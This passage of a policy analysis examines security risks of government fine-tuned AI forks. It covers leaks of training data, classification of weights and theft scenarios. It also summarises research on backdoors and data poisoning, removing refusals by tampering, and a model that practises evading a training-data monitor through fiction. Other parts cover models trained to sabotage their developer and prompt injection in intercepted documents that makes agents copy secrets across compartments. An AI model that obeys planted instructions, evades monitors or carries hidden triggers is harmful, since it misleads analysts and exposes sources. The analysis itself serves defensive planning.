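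The traces faded when the training data was more varied. Adding one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened them noticeably. With equal amounts of each, the investigator's average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the broad subject. General chat training left little or no trace. A fork trained on mixed intelligence reports would probably reveal much less about its training data than the baking model did.

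Training a separate adapter for each compartment helps an agency enforce need to know among its own staff. But because each adapter's training data is narrow by design, a stolen one could reveal its subject more clearly than one trained on broader data. Engineers could mix in unrelated text to make the subject harder to detect, though in some of the experiments this also made the model worse at learning what it was meant to learn.

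A newer method works better on mixed data. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared only the scores that the two models gave to each possible next word, and listed the words whose scores fine-tuning had raised most often. The method still worked when there was twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. It also separated the vocabularies of baking and computer code in a model trained on both.

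In a harder test, the researchers examined a 70-billion-weight Llama model that others had given 52 biases and then trained to conceal them. The method found words connected with at least a third of the biases. The results depended on the text the models read. One bias, which affected only answers in Spanish, showed up when that text was Spanish or multilingual.

This result is the most worrying for a large fork, although reports on thousands of subjects would be harder to untangle than 52 biases on a common theme. The method recovers words rather than reports, but a single word can itself be secret. If the recovered words included the name of a foreign radar that the agency was not supposed to know about, the radar's owner would learn that it had a leak.

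Two other tools could add detail. *WARP* (2026) compares the base and fine-tuned weights to estimate how much of the fine-tuning data came from each subject area, but it needs sample documents from the same source as that data, and a thief would rarely have them. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe in plain language how it differs from its base. An agency could use any of these methods to examine its own fork before sharing it. Comparing the models could reveal even more if someone had built the base model to leak the data it is later fine-tuned on.

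### Leaks between compartments

Some of the most likely leaks are to a model's own users. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised this problem about the Pentagon's training plan, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Mehta thought the data was unlikely to reach the public because the models would be made for military use. But if the whole department used the same model, it could give staff information they had no right to see.

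In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Brian Raymond, the former CIA analyst who runs Unstructured, says compartmentalization would be lost if a model learned from all the agency's files. In his example, an analyst who works on Iraq has no legitimate reason to read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology, but could ask the model for the real names of agents in an Asian country.

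An analyst might cross a classification boundary without meaning to. Suppose an analyst with a Secret clearance asks the fork how many missiles a factory can build each year. The fork might give a figure it learned from a single agent's report in a Top Secret compartment. The analyst couldn't tell where the figure came from and might put it in a Secret paper that hundreds of people read. Extraction experiments mostly count recovered text, so they would miss this kind of leak.

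*No More, No Less* (2026) points out that instructing a model to withhold secrets leaves them in its weights, and that a separate model for every user would cost too much. The paper proposes a control that limits which of the model's internal computations a user can reach on each request. This could help stop curious analysts from extracting secrets. But the control is reversible and leaves the weights unchanged, so someone who stole the weights could presumably run the model without it.

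### Comparing the remedies

Agencies can keep secrets out of the weights, divide them among several sets of weights, or try to limit what a single model memorises and reveals. The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence in this section.

| Remedy | Against a curious cleared user | Against a thief with the weights | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with access checks | Strong | Strong | Teaches the model no new skills |
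| One model or adapter per compartment | Strong if users load one at a time | Weak for whatever the thief takes | Many versions to train and test |
| Removing names and duplicates | Partial | Partial | Loss of useful detail |
| Output filters | Partial | None | Some harmless answers blocked |
| Differential privacy | Strong for facts found in few reports | Strong for facts found in few reports | Lower accuracy |

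Retrieval protects secrets best because they never enter the model's weights. In the systems that German describes, each group of analysts has its own library of documents, which software searches by meaning as well as by keyword. The Iraq analyst's library holds no reports on China, so no question can bring one up. Many of these systems also delete the questions and answers at the end of a session. To get the secrets, a thief would have to steal the library as well as the model. The protection depends on the agency correctly controlling who can use each library.

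Separate adapters are the best alternative when the model must learn a skill from secret material. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a system with one adapter for each level of access, in which a user's key selects exactly one adapter for each request.

Training a separate adapter for each compartment works less well for an analyst who belongs to three compartments and wants an answer that draws on all of them. The agency could train another adapter for that combination, but ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations. Even if only fifty were in use, the agency would have to train and test fifty adapters and replace them whenever the base model changed.

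An agency could also combine existing adapters when the analyst asks a question. *PermDoRA* (2026) tested this approach and found that the adapters interfered with one another. It scored how easily an observer could tell the protected subjects apart at about 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, and concluded that the design gives no strong guarantee of privacy. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) adds that distributing many adapters securely becomes impractical as the number of access levels grows.

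The evidence on repetition supports removing duplicates, which takes little effort. But software that deletes identical reports will miss ten reports that describe the same agent in different words, and Barbero and colleagues found that a model was more likely to memorise a problem that appeared in several versions. Removing names has a similar weakness, because a phrase such as "the deputy minister's driver" may still identify one person.

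Output filters check an answer before the user sees it. A filter that matches exact names or sentences will miss a paraphrase, and one that catches every secret needs a list of them all, which would itself be worth stealing. Filters are still useful as a second barrier for well-defined items such as agents' code names.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one report can affect the trained model. Imagine that an agency trains a fork twice, once with a particular report and once without it. For every possible result of the training, the method guarantees that

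P(result with the report) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the report) + δ

The same limit holds with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, one report can multiply the probability of any result by at most e, about 2.7. If the chance of training a fork that names a certain agent when asked is 1 in 10,000 without the report, it is at most about 2.7 in 10,000 with it.

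The protection weakens quickly if several reports name the same agent, because the factor applies once for each report and becomes e^(kε) for k reports. With ε = 1, the factor for an agent named in five reports is e⁵, or about 148, so the chance could be as high as 1.5%. With ten reports the factor is about 22,000, and the formula no longer rules out anything in this example.

These are upper limits, and the real risk may be much lower. To reduce the factor for five reports back to e, engineers could set ε to 0.2, but this normally makes the trained model much less accurate. They could also treat all the reports about one agent as a single record, but they would first have to find every report that mentions the agent, including those that use a code name or no name.

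To train with differential privacy, engineers calculate how each training example would change the model's weights, limit the size of that change, and add random noise to the total. Noor and colleagues did this with ε = 5 and δ = 1/100,000 and recovered none of the secret values in 9,600 attempts, even though some had appeared fifty times in the training data. Limiting the changes without adding noise helped with some models, but for Gemma 3 it raised the share of values recovered from 62% to 83% among those that had appeared fifty times.

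The zero is encouraging, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. At ε = 5, the main factor in the guarantee is 148 for a value that appears once. For a value that appears fifty times, it is e²⁵⁰, which provides no protection. The result therefore depends on the attacks the researchers tried, and they warn that stronger ones might succeed.

Accuracy also fell on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma 2 and from 78.8% to 47.4% for Llama. VaultGemma, which its makers had trained with differential privacy from the start, fell to 32.4%, about the same as guessing. Larger models might lose less accuracy, but a fork that lost this much would be of little use to an analyst.

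Differential privacy protects information found in only a few records, but a compartment's main secret may appear in all of them. If a thousand reports discuss the same satellite, the model can learn that the satellite exists without depending on any one report. Differential privacy is therefore better at protecting an individual source than a whole programme, a limit that matters more to intelligence agencies than to hospitals or banks.

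The guarantee applies to the finished weights, so it holds however a thief analyses them, including by comparing them with the base model.

### How to classify weights trained on secrets

American rules for marking new documents suggest that a trained model should carry the highest classification of any data it was trained on. ClearanceJobs' *What you need to know about derivative classification* (2020) gives the example of an employee who summarises several documents and uses only a few sentences from a Top Secret one. The summary is Top Secret until security officials decide otherwise.

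The rule for contractors, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, also requires the writer to list the sources and adopt the longest period of secrecy among them. *Securing sensitive AI*, an article by the contractor Everforth ECS, applies the same logic to AI, stating that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification". This is the company's view, not an official rule.

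Rules for marking classified documents are hard to apply to model weights. According to training slides hosted by the National Academies, staff should mark a document at the highest level of classified information "contained in the new document". An official can read a summary to see what it contains, but nobody can read a trillion weights that way. A model fine-tuned on a million reports might have memorised the most secret one in full or kept nothing of it.

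Testing cannot yet establish which secrets can be recovered from a fine-tuned model. Noor and colleagues checked whether standard statistical measures of memorisation could predict which addresses and phone numbers a model would output. The best measure scored 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An official who relied on such a measure to declare a fork free of Top Secret material would often be wrong about individual secrets.

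Classifying a model at the highest level of its training data may not be enough. A post on a Canisius University blog argues that a model trained on several sources may learn connections more secret than any of the sources, and that nobody can guarantee otherwise. Intelligence officers face the same problem when they combine harmless facts into a revealing picture, but a model can combine far more facts. This is an argument for testing the model for such connections rather than automatically raising its classification, since the same reasoning would apply again at each higher level.

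The safest policy for now is to classify a fine-tuned model at the highest level of its training data, and to lower that level only when officials have specific evidence for doing so, such as a strong privacy guarantee for the most sensitive reports. This would make models harder to use and share. If engineers added one compartmented report to a million Secret ones, only people on that compartment's list could use the model. Agencies could not pass it freely through the model exchanges that the June 2026 memorandum ordered, and an ally barred from seeing one of the reports might not be able to receive the model.

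Under the contractor rule, if only a small part of an otherwise unclassified document is secret, the writer should put that part in a classified addendum whenever possible. Engineers can reduce these burdens in a similar way by leaving the base model unclassified, training one adapter on Secret reports and another on the compartmented ones, and marking each file separately. An agency could then share the Secret adapter widely and withdraw the compartmented one without retraining anything else. Merging the adapters into the full weights would remove this option, because the whole model would then need the higher marking.

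## What harm a leaked government fork could do

The harm from a leaked government fork would depend on what it contained and who had it. A criminal gang would mostly want the model's abilities. A foreign intelligence service might care more about which of its officials the agency was listening to, and a rival AI company would want to know how the vendor had built the model. The durations in this table are rough judgements.

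| Harm | Who gains most | What they need | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model's abilities | Criminals and hostile states | AI hardware and people to run it | About three months for general abilities, six or seven for hacking, longer for rare skills |
| Exposure of sources and collection priorities | States the agency spies on | A fork trained on secrets, and files to check the results against | Up to decades |
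| Inputs that mislead the agency's analysis | States the agency spies on | A way to get false material in front of the agency | Until the agency replaces the fork, perhaps longer |
| Loss of the vendor's technology | Rival AI developers | Researchers who can study the weights | Months to a few years |
| Damage with allies and the public | Rival states and the agency's critics | Publicity, or an ally who finds out | Hard to predict |

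### Do fewer refusals make a fork more dangerous?

Claude Gov refuses less often than ordinary Claude, but this difference adds little to the danger of a leak, because anyone who steals a model's weights can soon train its refusals away.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open models, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering. For every model, they found at least one kind of tampering that made it comply with harmful requests while keeping most of its general ability. According to *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, an expert cut the refusals of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, from 100% to 5% on standard tests in about ten hours, using less than $500 of computing. That account is second-hand, but it is consistent with a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), cited by Gomes (2026) in *The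 Open-Weight Paradox*, that a few dozen training examples can remove safeguards in minutes.

It is also unclear whether a government fork refuses fewer of the most dangerous requests. Anthropic advertised that Claude Gov refuses classified material less often, but has not said that the model is more likely to help with biological weapons.

The safeguards on a stolen model would offer very little protection against a state. If someone published the model, they might hold back amateurs for only days or weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that many users of open models have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. Most people who downloaded a stolen model would also be amateurs, but one skilled person could remove the safeguards and post the altered copy for everyone else.

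The reply is stronger for a model that never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose makers filtered such material out of the original training text. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on 300 million tokens. Training for longer would cost an attacker little, but collecting good enough data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. If a vendor filtered its public model but built the government version from an unfiltered one, a leaked fork would contain knowledge that the public model lacked. No vendor is publicly known to do this.

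A thief also escapes every safeguard outside the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists monitoring, filters, bans on abusive users and withdrawal of the model as measures that a developer permanently loses once weights are public. This is a large loss, but it would be just as large if someone stole the vendor's public model. In one respect, stealing the fork removes less protection, because Claude Gov's monitor only keeps a log.

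Losing a fork would do more harm than losing the public model mainly because of the fork's specialised skills and any secrets it has learned. Its fewer refusals would save a thief perhaps a few days' work.

### How quickly the model's lead disappears

A thief has little reason to use a stolen model for ordinary tasks if a free open model is just as good. How long open models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a reasonable measure of how long a stolen fork's general abilities would be worth having.

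*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures closed models' lead as the time since a public closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, but the 93-day gap is more relevant here because a thief has no reason to avoid Chinese models.

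Other estimates of the overall gap are close to Raschka's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates for open models, estimated 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Closed models have a longer lead over open ones in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's index of cyber ability, between two OpenAI models released in March (157) and April (162). In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give 171 for the leading closed models and warn that some scores come from only a few tests. AISI's tests, which ended before the summer's open models came out, found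 a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

A fork is usually some months old by the time anyone could steal it, because the vendor has to adapt it and the government has to test it. The thief's remaining lead is roughly

remaining lead = gap between closed and open models − age of the fork's base model

If the vendor released the base model four months before the theft, the thief gets no lead in general ability but a lead of two or three months in hacking. If the base model is a year old, the thief could get a better model by downloading an open one. An agency that wants the newest models therefore takes a bigger risk with each copy.

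This formula may underestimate the lead for three reasons. First, the gaps come largely from public tests, which developers can prepare for. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared results on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Second, models with similar average scores can differ greatly on the tasks that matter most. In NIST's tests, Kimi K3, an earlier version of the current leader, failed in all 41 attempts to write an exploit that gave an attacker full control of a target, while the best models for hacking succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. Third, as Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so a fork of one of those could stay ahead for longer than any of these figures suggest.

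Running the model would be another obstacle, at least for small groups. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and even the smaller of two recommended set-ups needs at least eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Mozilla described the model as open but said most people who have it can't run it. A fork of similar size would need similar hardware. A state has that hardware, and a gang might rent it, though it would have to hide what it was running.

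A leaked model's specialised skills could keep their value longer than its general ones. Open models improve quickly at programming because programming examples are everywhere, but many spoken dialects are rarely written down. If a model like Unit 8200's leaked, a government could use it to search its own citizens' phone calls in a dialect that no open model understood well. Open models might take years to catch up, because nobody else may have comparable recordings to train on.

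### Sources and collection priorities

Secrets keep their value after a better model comes out. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information generally limited the secrecy of records to 25 years, but allowed the identities of human sources to stay secret for more than 50. An agent recruited at 30 may still be alive 50 years later, and the agent's children may still live in the same country.

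The harm from a leaked fork depends almost entirely on its training data, since a fork trained only on invented cables cannot expose real agents. A fork trained on real reports can endanger an agent without naming anyone. If it produces a detail from a meeting that only six officials attended, a hostile service can investigate all six to find the agent.

Collection priorities are easier to expose than individual sources, since they appear in many reports rather than one. Even a fork that contains no secrets may reveal them. If a vendor worked hard to improve the model's grasp of one rare dialect, an outsider could test the fork on several dialects and see which had improved most. This is weak evidence, because a vendor may choose a dialect for many reasons, but a counter-intelligence service could combine it with other clues.

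Priorities usually become outdated sooner than names, and a five-year-old target list may be of little use to a spy. Long-running technical programmes, such as a way of intercepting a particular type of radio, are an exception, because a target that learns of the programme can change its radios.

### False reports tested on a stolen copy

A hostile service could also use the stolen fork to test deceptions without the tests appearing in the agency's logs. It might write a thousand versions of a false report about a missile base, have the fork summarise each one, and keep the version that the fork treated as most reliable. It would then try to get that version into the agency's files, perhaps through a double agent.

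Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A stolen fork would be more useful for this because it is the same model the agency uses. Attacks that work on the stolen copy might still fail against the agency's system, because the thief would probably lack the agency's document library and the instructions that its software adds to each question. Both affect the model's answers.

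The strongest reason to protect a fork that has learned no secrets is that a thief could use it to test false reports meant to mislead the agency's copy. A model on a classified network does not change until someone replaces it, so a false report that works on the stolen copy will probably keep working on the agency's. Replacing the fork helps, but the new version may have some of the same weaknesses if the vendor fine-tunes it on the same examples.

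### The vendor's technology

For the vendor, losing the government's copy is almost as bad as losing its own. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that access to weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them. In language models tested from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, times as much computing as the leader to reach the same performance.

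A thief would learn only part of this from the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that much of the knowledge is in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. The weights don't include, for example, a record of the failed experiments that led to the finished model.

A rival could get more by distillation, training its own model on the stolen model's answers. Commercial customers can attempt this too, but the vendor can limit how many questions they ask or close their accounts, which it could not do to a rival running a stolen copy. The rival would keep what its model had learned even after the stolen one was obsolete, so this harm could outlast the three-month lead. It is unclear how long it would last, because the vendor would be improving its own models at the same time.

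### Allies and the public

If the training data included reports from an ally, a leak would expose that ally, even though it had no control over the fork. Allies can react quickly to leaks. In May 2017, after American officials leaked details of the Manchester Arena bombing to the press, British police stopped sharing information about the investigation with the United States. They resumed within about a day, after receiving assurances. An agency would find it harder to give convincing assurances about a leaked fork, because it could not say exactly which of the ally's secrets the fork contained.

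The public reaction would depend on what the leak revealed. A fork that was good at summarising foreign news would not embarrass anyone, but one trained on private phone calls could expose people who were never suspected of anything. Evidence that the agency had misused the fork would add to the damage. The vendor might also lose foreign customers who had not realised how closely it worked with intelligence agencies. These effects are very hard to estimate, and I would not put a number on them even with better evidence.

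### The Shadow Brokers and Vault 7

No government fork is known to have leaked, but other secret government tools have. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. On 14 April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it.

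On 12 May, North Korean hackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The British government estimated that it cost the National Health Service in England £92 million, and estimates of the worldwide cost reached $4 billion. On 27 June, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, which combined EternalBlue with stolen passwords. Its main target was Ukraine, but it spread around the world and cost the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

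The CIA lost its tools when Joshua Schulte, one of its programmers, copied them in 2016 and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing documents about them in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. An internal CIA review estimated that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Even the lower figure is more than the 125 gigabytes that a heavily compressed fork with a trillion weights might take up. American prosecutors said the leak had cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars. The documents also exposed past operations, because the security company Symantec matched them to attacks on 40 targets in 16 countries.

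In these cases the NSA lost the tools, but hospitals and shipping companies suffered much of the damage, and a leaked model might hurt similar victims. The cases also show that a leaked model could do harm even if open models would catch up within months. WannaCry came 28 days after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and NotPetya came 74 days after, both well within the six or seven months by which closed models lead open ones in hacking.

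Microsoft could fix the flaw behind EternalBlue, and the tool then stopped working on every computer that installed the fix. Nobody can disable a copied model this way, so it will work as well in ten years as on the day it was stolen. But a fork is harder to do harm with, because it needs expensive hardware and someone to direct it, whereas EternalBlue was a small program that worked immediately on ordinary computers. A fork's lead over free models will also shrink as they improve.

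Defenders can still fix the flaws that a stolen model might find, ideally by using a similar model to find them first, but they now have less time to do it. In 2017, organisations had 59 days to install Microsoft's fix before the WannaCry attack, and many still had not installed it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates.

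### If a rival state stole the fork and stayed silent

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a fork that the agency fine-tuned on reports from one compartment. The service has a strong incentive to keep the theft secret. It can use the fork to look for the agency's sources and to test false reports, and it can pass the weights to its own AI developers. It can also spread out its arrests of the agency's agents so that each loss looks like bad luck.

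An agency may never find out that its fork has leaked. The CIA's review of Vault 7 concluded that if a state had taken the data and not published it, the agency might still not have known about the loss. Something similar seems to have happened to the NSA. Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have copied the tools from an attack the group had observed.

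An agency therefore has to do much of the work of limiting the harm before it knows of any theft. The most useful step is probably to keep an exact list of the reports used to train each fork. If the agency later discovers a theft, it can use the list to work out which sources might be at risk. Without the list, it would have to guess who was exposed or assume that everyone in the compartment was.

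It could also replace the fork on a fixed schedule. If it does so every six months, and a theft is equally likely at any time, the thief has on average three months to use false reports tested on the stolen copy. With yearly replacement, the average is six months. However, each replacement requires another round of training and testing, and replacing the fork does not protect secrets already stolen.

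A third measure is for the agency to add reports about an invented agent to the training data and watch for signs that a foreign service is looking for that person. This works only if the model memorises the reports and the thief finds and believes them. The invented agent could also appear in answers to the agency's own analysts and mislead them, so the agency would need a filter to catch the name.

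An agency that suspects someone stole its fork must decide whether to move agents whom the thief might identify. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 10% chance that someone stole the fork and a 20% chance that a thief could identify a particular agent from it. The agent then faces a 2% risk of exposure. Moving the agent abroad would remove the risk but end the reporting, so the agency might reasonably wait. If it confirms the theft, the risk rises to 20%, and waiting becomes much harder to defend. Good detection is therefore worth paying for, even though it cannot recover the weights.

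Governments can also try to deter such thefts. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy for deterring state theft and sabotage of AI as the top priority. I doubt threats would work against a thief nobody has noticed, so deterrence also depends on detection.

### If someone published the fork online

If an insider posts the same fork on the internet, the agency at least knows about the leak, but foreign services, criminals, journalists and hobbyists can all search the weights at once and share what they find.

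Getting the copies removed would help only a little. Bengio and colleagues note that when hosting sites take a model down, many casual users give up, but determined ones can still find it elsewhere. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, the company sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating. A public request from the agency would also confirm that the fork was genuine.

The agency's first job would be to protect people. It could use its list of training reports to decide which agents to warn or move, starting with those who appeared most often, since the model is most likely to have memorised details about them. It should also tell any ally whose reports were on the list before the ally learns of the leak from the news. Meanwhile, analysts would have to stop relying on the fork for anything an adversary might want to distort, and use an older system or another vendor's model until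 a replacement was ready.

The vendor would have to help the people whose computers were at risk. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities. If the stolen model were published, that time would end at once for that model. The vendor could respond to the leak of a new base model by offering hospitals, power companies and software makers priority access to it or to something better. Attackers would gain little from a base model that was already six or seven months old, because they could already download open models with similar abilities.

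If the weights had a watermark, it could help investigators find the insider. The agency and the vendor would still need to agree in advance who calls whom and which of the vendor's staff have the clearance to hear what was in the training data. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked plans for responding to AI security incidents third for cost-effectiveness, which seems right because a plan costs little to write and is very hard to improvise.

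Some of the harm would come from the fork's errors. People would ask it to name informants, and it would sometimes invent an answer. A militia might act on a name without checking whether it came from a real report. The agency could not easily save an innocent person by denying the claim, because if it denied only the false names, its silence about the others would suggest they were real.

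## Tampering, hostile inputs and unsafe behaviour

A government fork can give wrong or harmful answers even if nobody has stolen it. An adversary could corrupt the text the base model was trained on, the finished weights, the delivered file, the fine-tuning data or the documents the fork processes in use. A fork could also misbehave without an adversary, as a commercial model did in a British test in July 2026.

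Most research on tampering concerns backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a name. A foreign intelligence service might want a government model to summarise reports accurately unless they mention a certain missile unit, and then to understate the unit's strength. An analyst who worked on other subjects could use that model for years without noticing anything wrong. No such backdoor in a government model is publicly known.

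### Poisoned training data

Base models learn from vast amounts of public web text, which anyone can add to. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which becomes impractical as training sets grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger with gibberish to the training data, then checked whether the models wrote gibberish after the trigger.

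At every model size in the study, 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison the model, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Training on more clean text did not protect the larger models, so an attacker may not need many more documents to poison a frontier model, although frontier models are far larger than any in the study.

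It is less clear that such a backdoor would reach an agency. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtle bias about missile units might take more poisoned documents to create. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language to German slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. Poisoning the web is a poor way to target one agency, because the attacker cannot know which vendor will collect the text or which base model the agency will choose.

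### A base model altered by an insider

An employee of the vendor could plant a backdoor more directly, by adding poisoned examples to the last stage of training or by secretly fine-tuning the finished weights and replacing the official copy. The model would then go through little or no further training that could weaken the backdoor. The Pentagon argued in court that Anthropic itself might manipulate its model, but an employee working for a foreign intelligence service would endanger both Anthropic and the Pentagon.

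Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's pre-release checks would catch a bad model, using three models that had learned in training to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models and did not flag the harmless ones. But the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide their behaviour, whereas an insider would probably use a trigger to hide it.

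An altered base model can also leak the agency's own data. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained open models to respond to a special instruction by repeating the questions from any data a customer later used to fine-tune them. After fine-tuning these models as a customer would, they recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 questions word for word in a realistic setting and 94.9% in an ideal one. They only had to send prompts to extract the questions, and they found a way around the one defence they tried.

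On an air-gapped network, the maker of such a model couldn't send the prompts itself, so it would need a stolen copy of the model or an accomplice among the agency's users. Even so, an agency that fine-tunes an open model on secrets should care a great deal about who first trained it, because nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden response of this kind.

### A file changed in transfer

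Someone could also alter the model on its way from the vendor to the agency, but this is the easiest kind of tampering to catch. A hash reveals any change to the file, but an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the hash that came with it. A digital signature solves this problem. The vendor signs the hash with a private key, and the agency checks the signature with a matching public key that it obtained separately. An attacker without the private key cannot make a valid signature for the altered file.

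The signature has to cover everything that shapes the model's answers, including the software that runs it and the standing instructions that the software adds to each question. If the agency checks only the weights, an attacker can instead add an instruction to play down a missile unit. The agency also has to make its own signature if its engineers compress the model or merge an adapter into it, since the new weights will no longer match the vendor's signature.

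Like a matching hash, a valid signature would not reveal a backdoor that an insider added before the vendor signed the file.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues repeated their experiment on fine-tuning, which uses datasets much smaller than the web that an agency might expect to be able to check. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and hardly changed when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally and did about as well on standard tests as one fine-tuned on clean data.

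Spot checks are therefore weak protection. Suppose an agency fine-tunes a fork on a million reports, of which 250 are poisoned. (The number needed for a fork could be higher or lower.) An inspector who reads 1,000 reports at random will come across at least one poisoned report with probability

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 22%

To raise this to 95%, the inspector would have to read about 12,000 reports, and would still have to recognise the poisoned one.

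Screening the data in separate batches can also fail because adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. In one experiment, a version of the open model Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

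Clarke and colleagues suggest that contrast explains the result. In the poisoned lists, the name and the task always appear together, so training tends to link the hidden trait to the task. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the trait, so training links the trait to the name instead. Neither longer training on the poisoned lists alone nor unrelated clean data had this effect.

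The number lists work only if the model that writes them and the model that learns from them start from the same weights, which would make the method hard to use against a closed model. But the researchers found the same pattern with ordinary text. Training Qwen3-8B on old-fashioned bird names made it answer like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of cases when the prompt mentioned Michael, and modern bird names raised this to 71.9%. The effect on harmful behaviour was smaller. Training on examples of cheating on tasks, paired with an unusual instruction, produced misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about the same as the untrained model. Diluting the cheating examples with clean ones raised the rate to 15.7%.

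These were small models, and nobody has shown the effect in a frontier model. But the researchers trained them with adapters, a method an agency might well use for a fork. If two offices each supply a batch of reports, screening each batch separately could correctly show that each is harmless alone but miss their combined effect, so the agency should also test a model trained on the combined set.

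A screen can also miss harmful data because an attacker has practised against it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude act as the attacker. It had to write fine-tuning examples that would teach bad behaviour to a small experimental model without alerting a monitor much like the one that checks Anthropic's own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by putting the bad behaviour into fiction and role-play.

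The game favoured the attacker by letting it practise on the defender's monitor, which an attacker could not normally do. Still, the use of fiction is a problem for government forks, because vendors without access to secrets have to train them on invented material. A screen that treats every story as suspicious would also reject the fictional embassy cables, while a more lenient one would let through harmful material written as fiction.

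### Hostile text in collected documents

Anyone who writes a document that a language model reads can hide an instruction in it, so an adversary may not need to tamper with the model itself. This technique, known as prompt injection, works because the model receives its instructions and the documents as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed to instructions planted in documents because they deliberately collect documents written by their adversaries. A foreign ministry that expects an agency to intercept its emails could add an instruction for any AI system to describe an attached plan as abandoned. An air gap would not keep the instruction out, because the agency itself would copy the email onto the secret network.

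If the fork only answers questions, the likely result is a false summary. The danger is greater if the fork works as an agent, meaning that software lets it take actions such as searching files, running code or sending messages. A hidden instruction could make an agent search several compartments and copy what it finds into a report for people cleared for only one of them. The ministry would not receive the report directly, but the secrets would reach people with no need to know.

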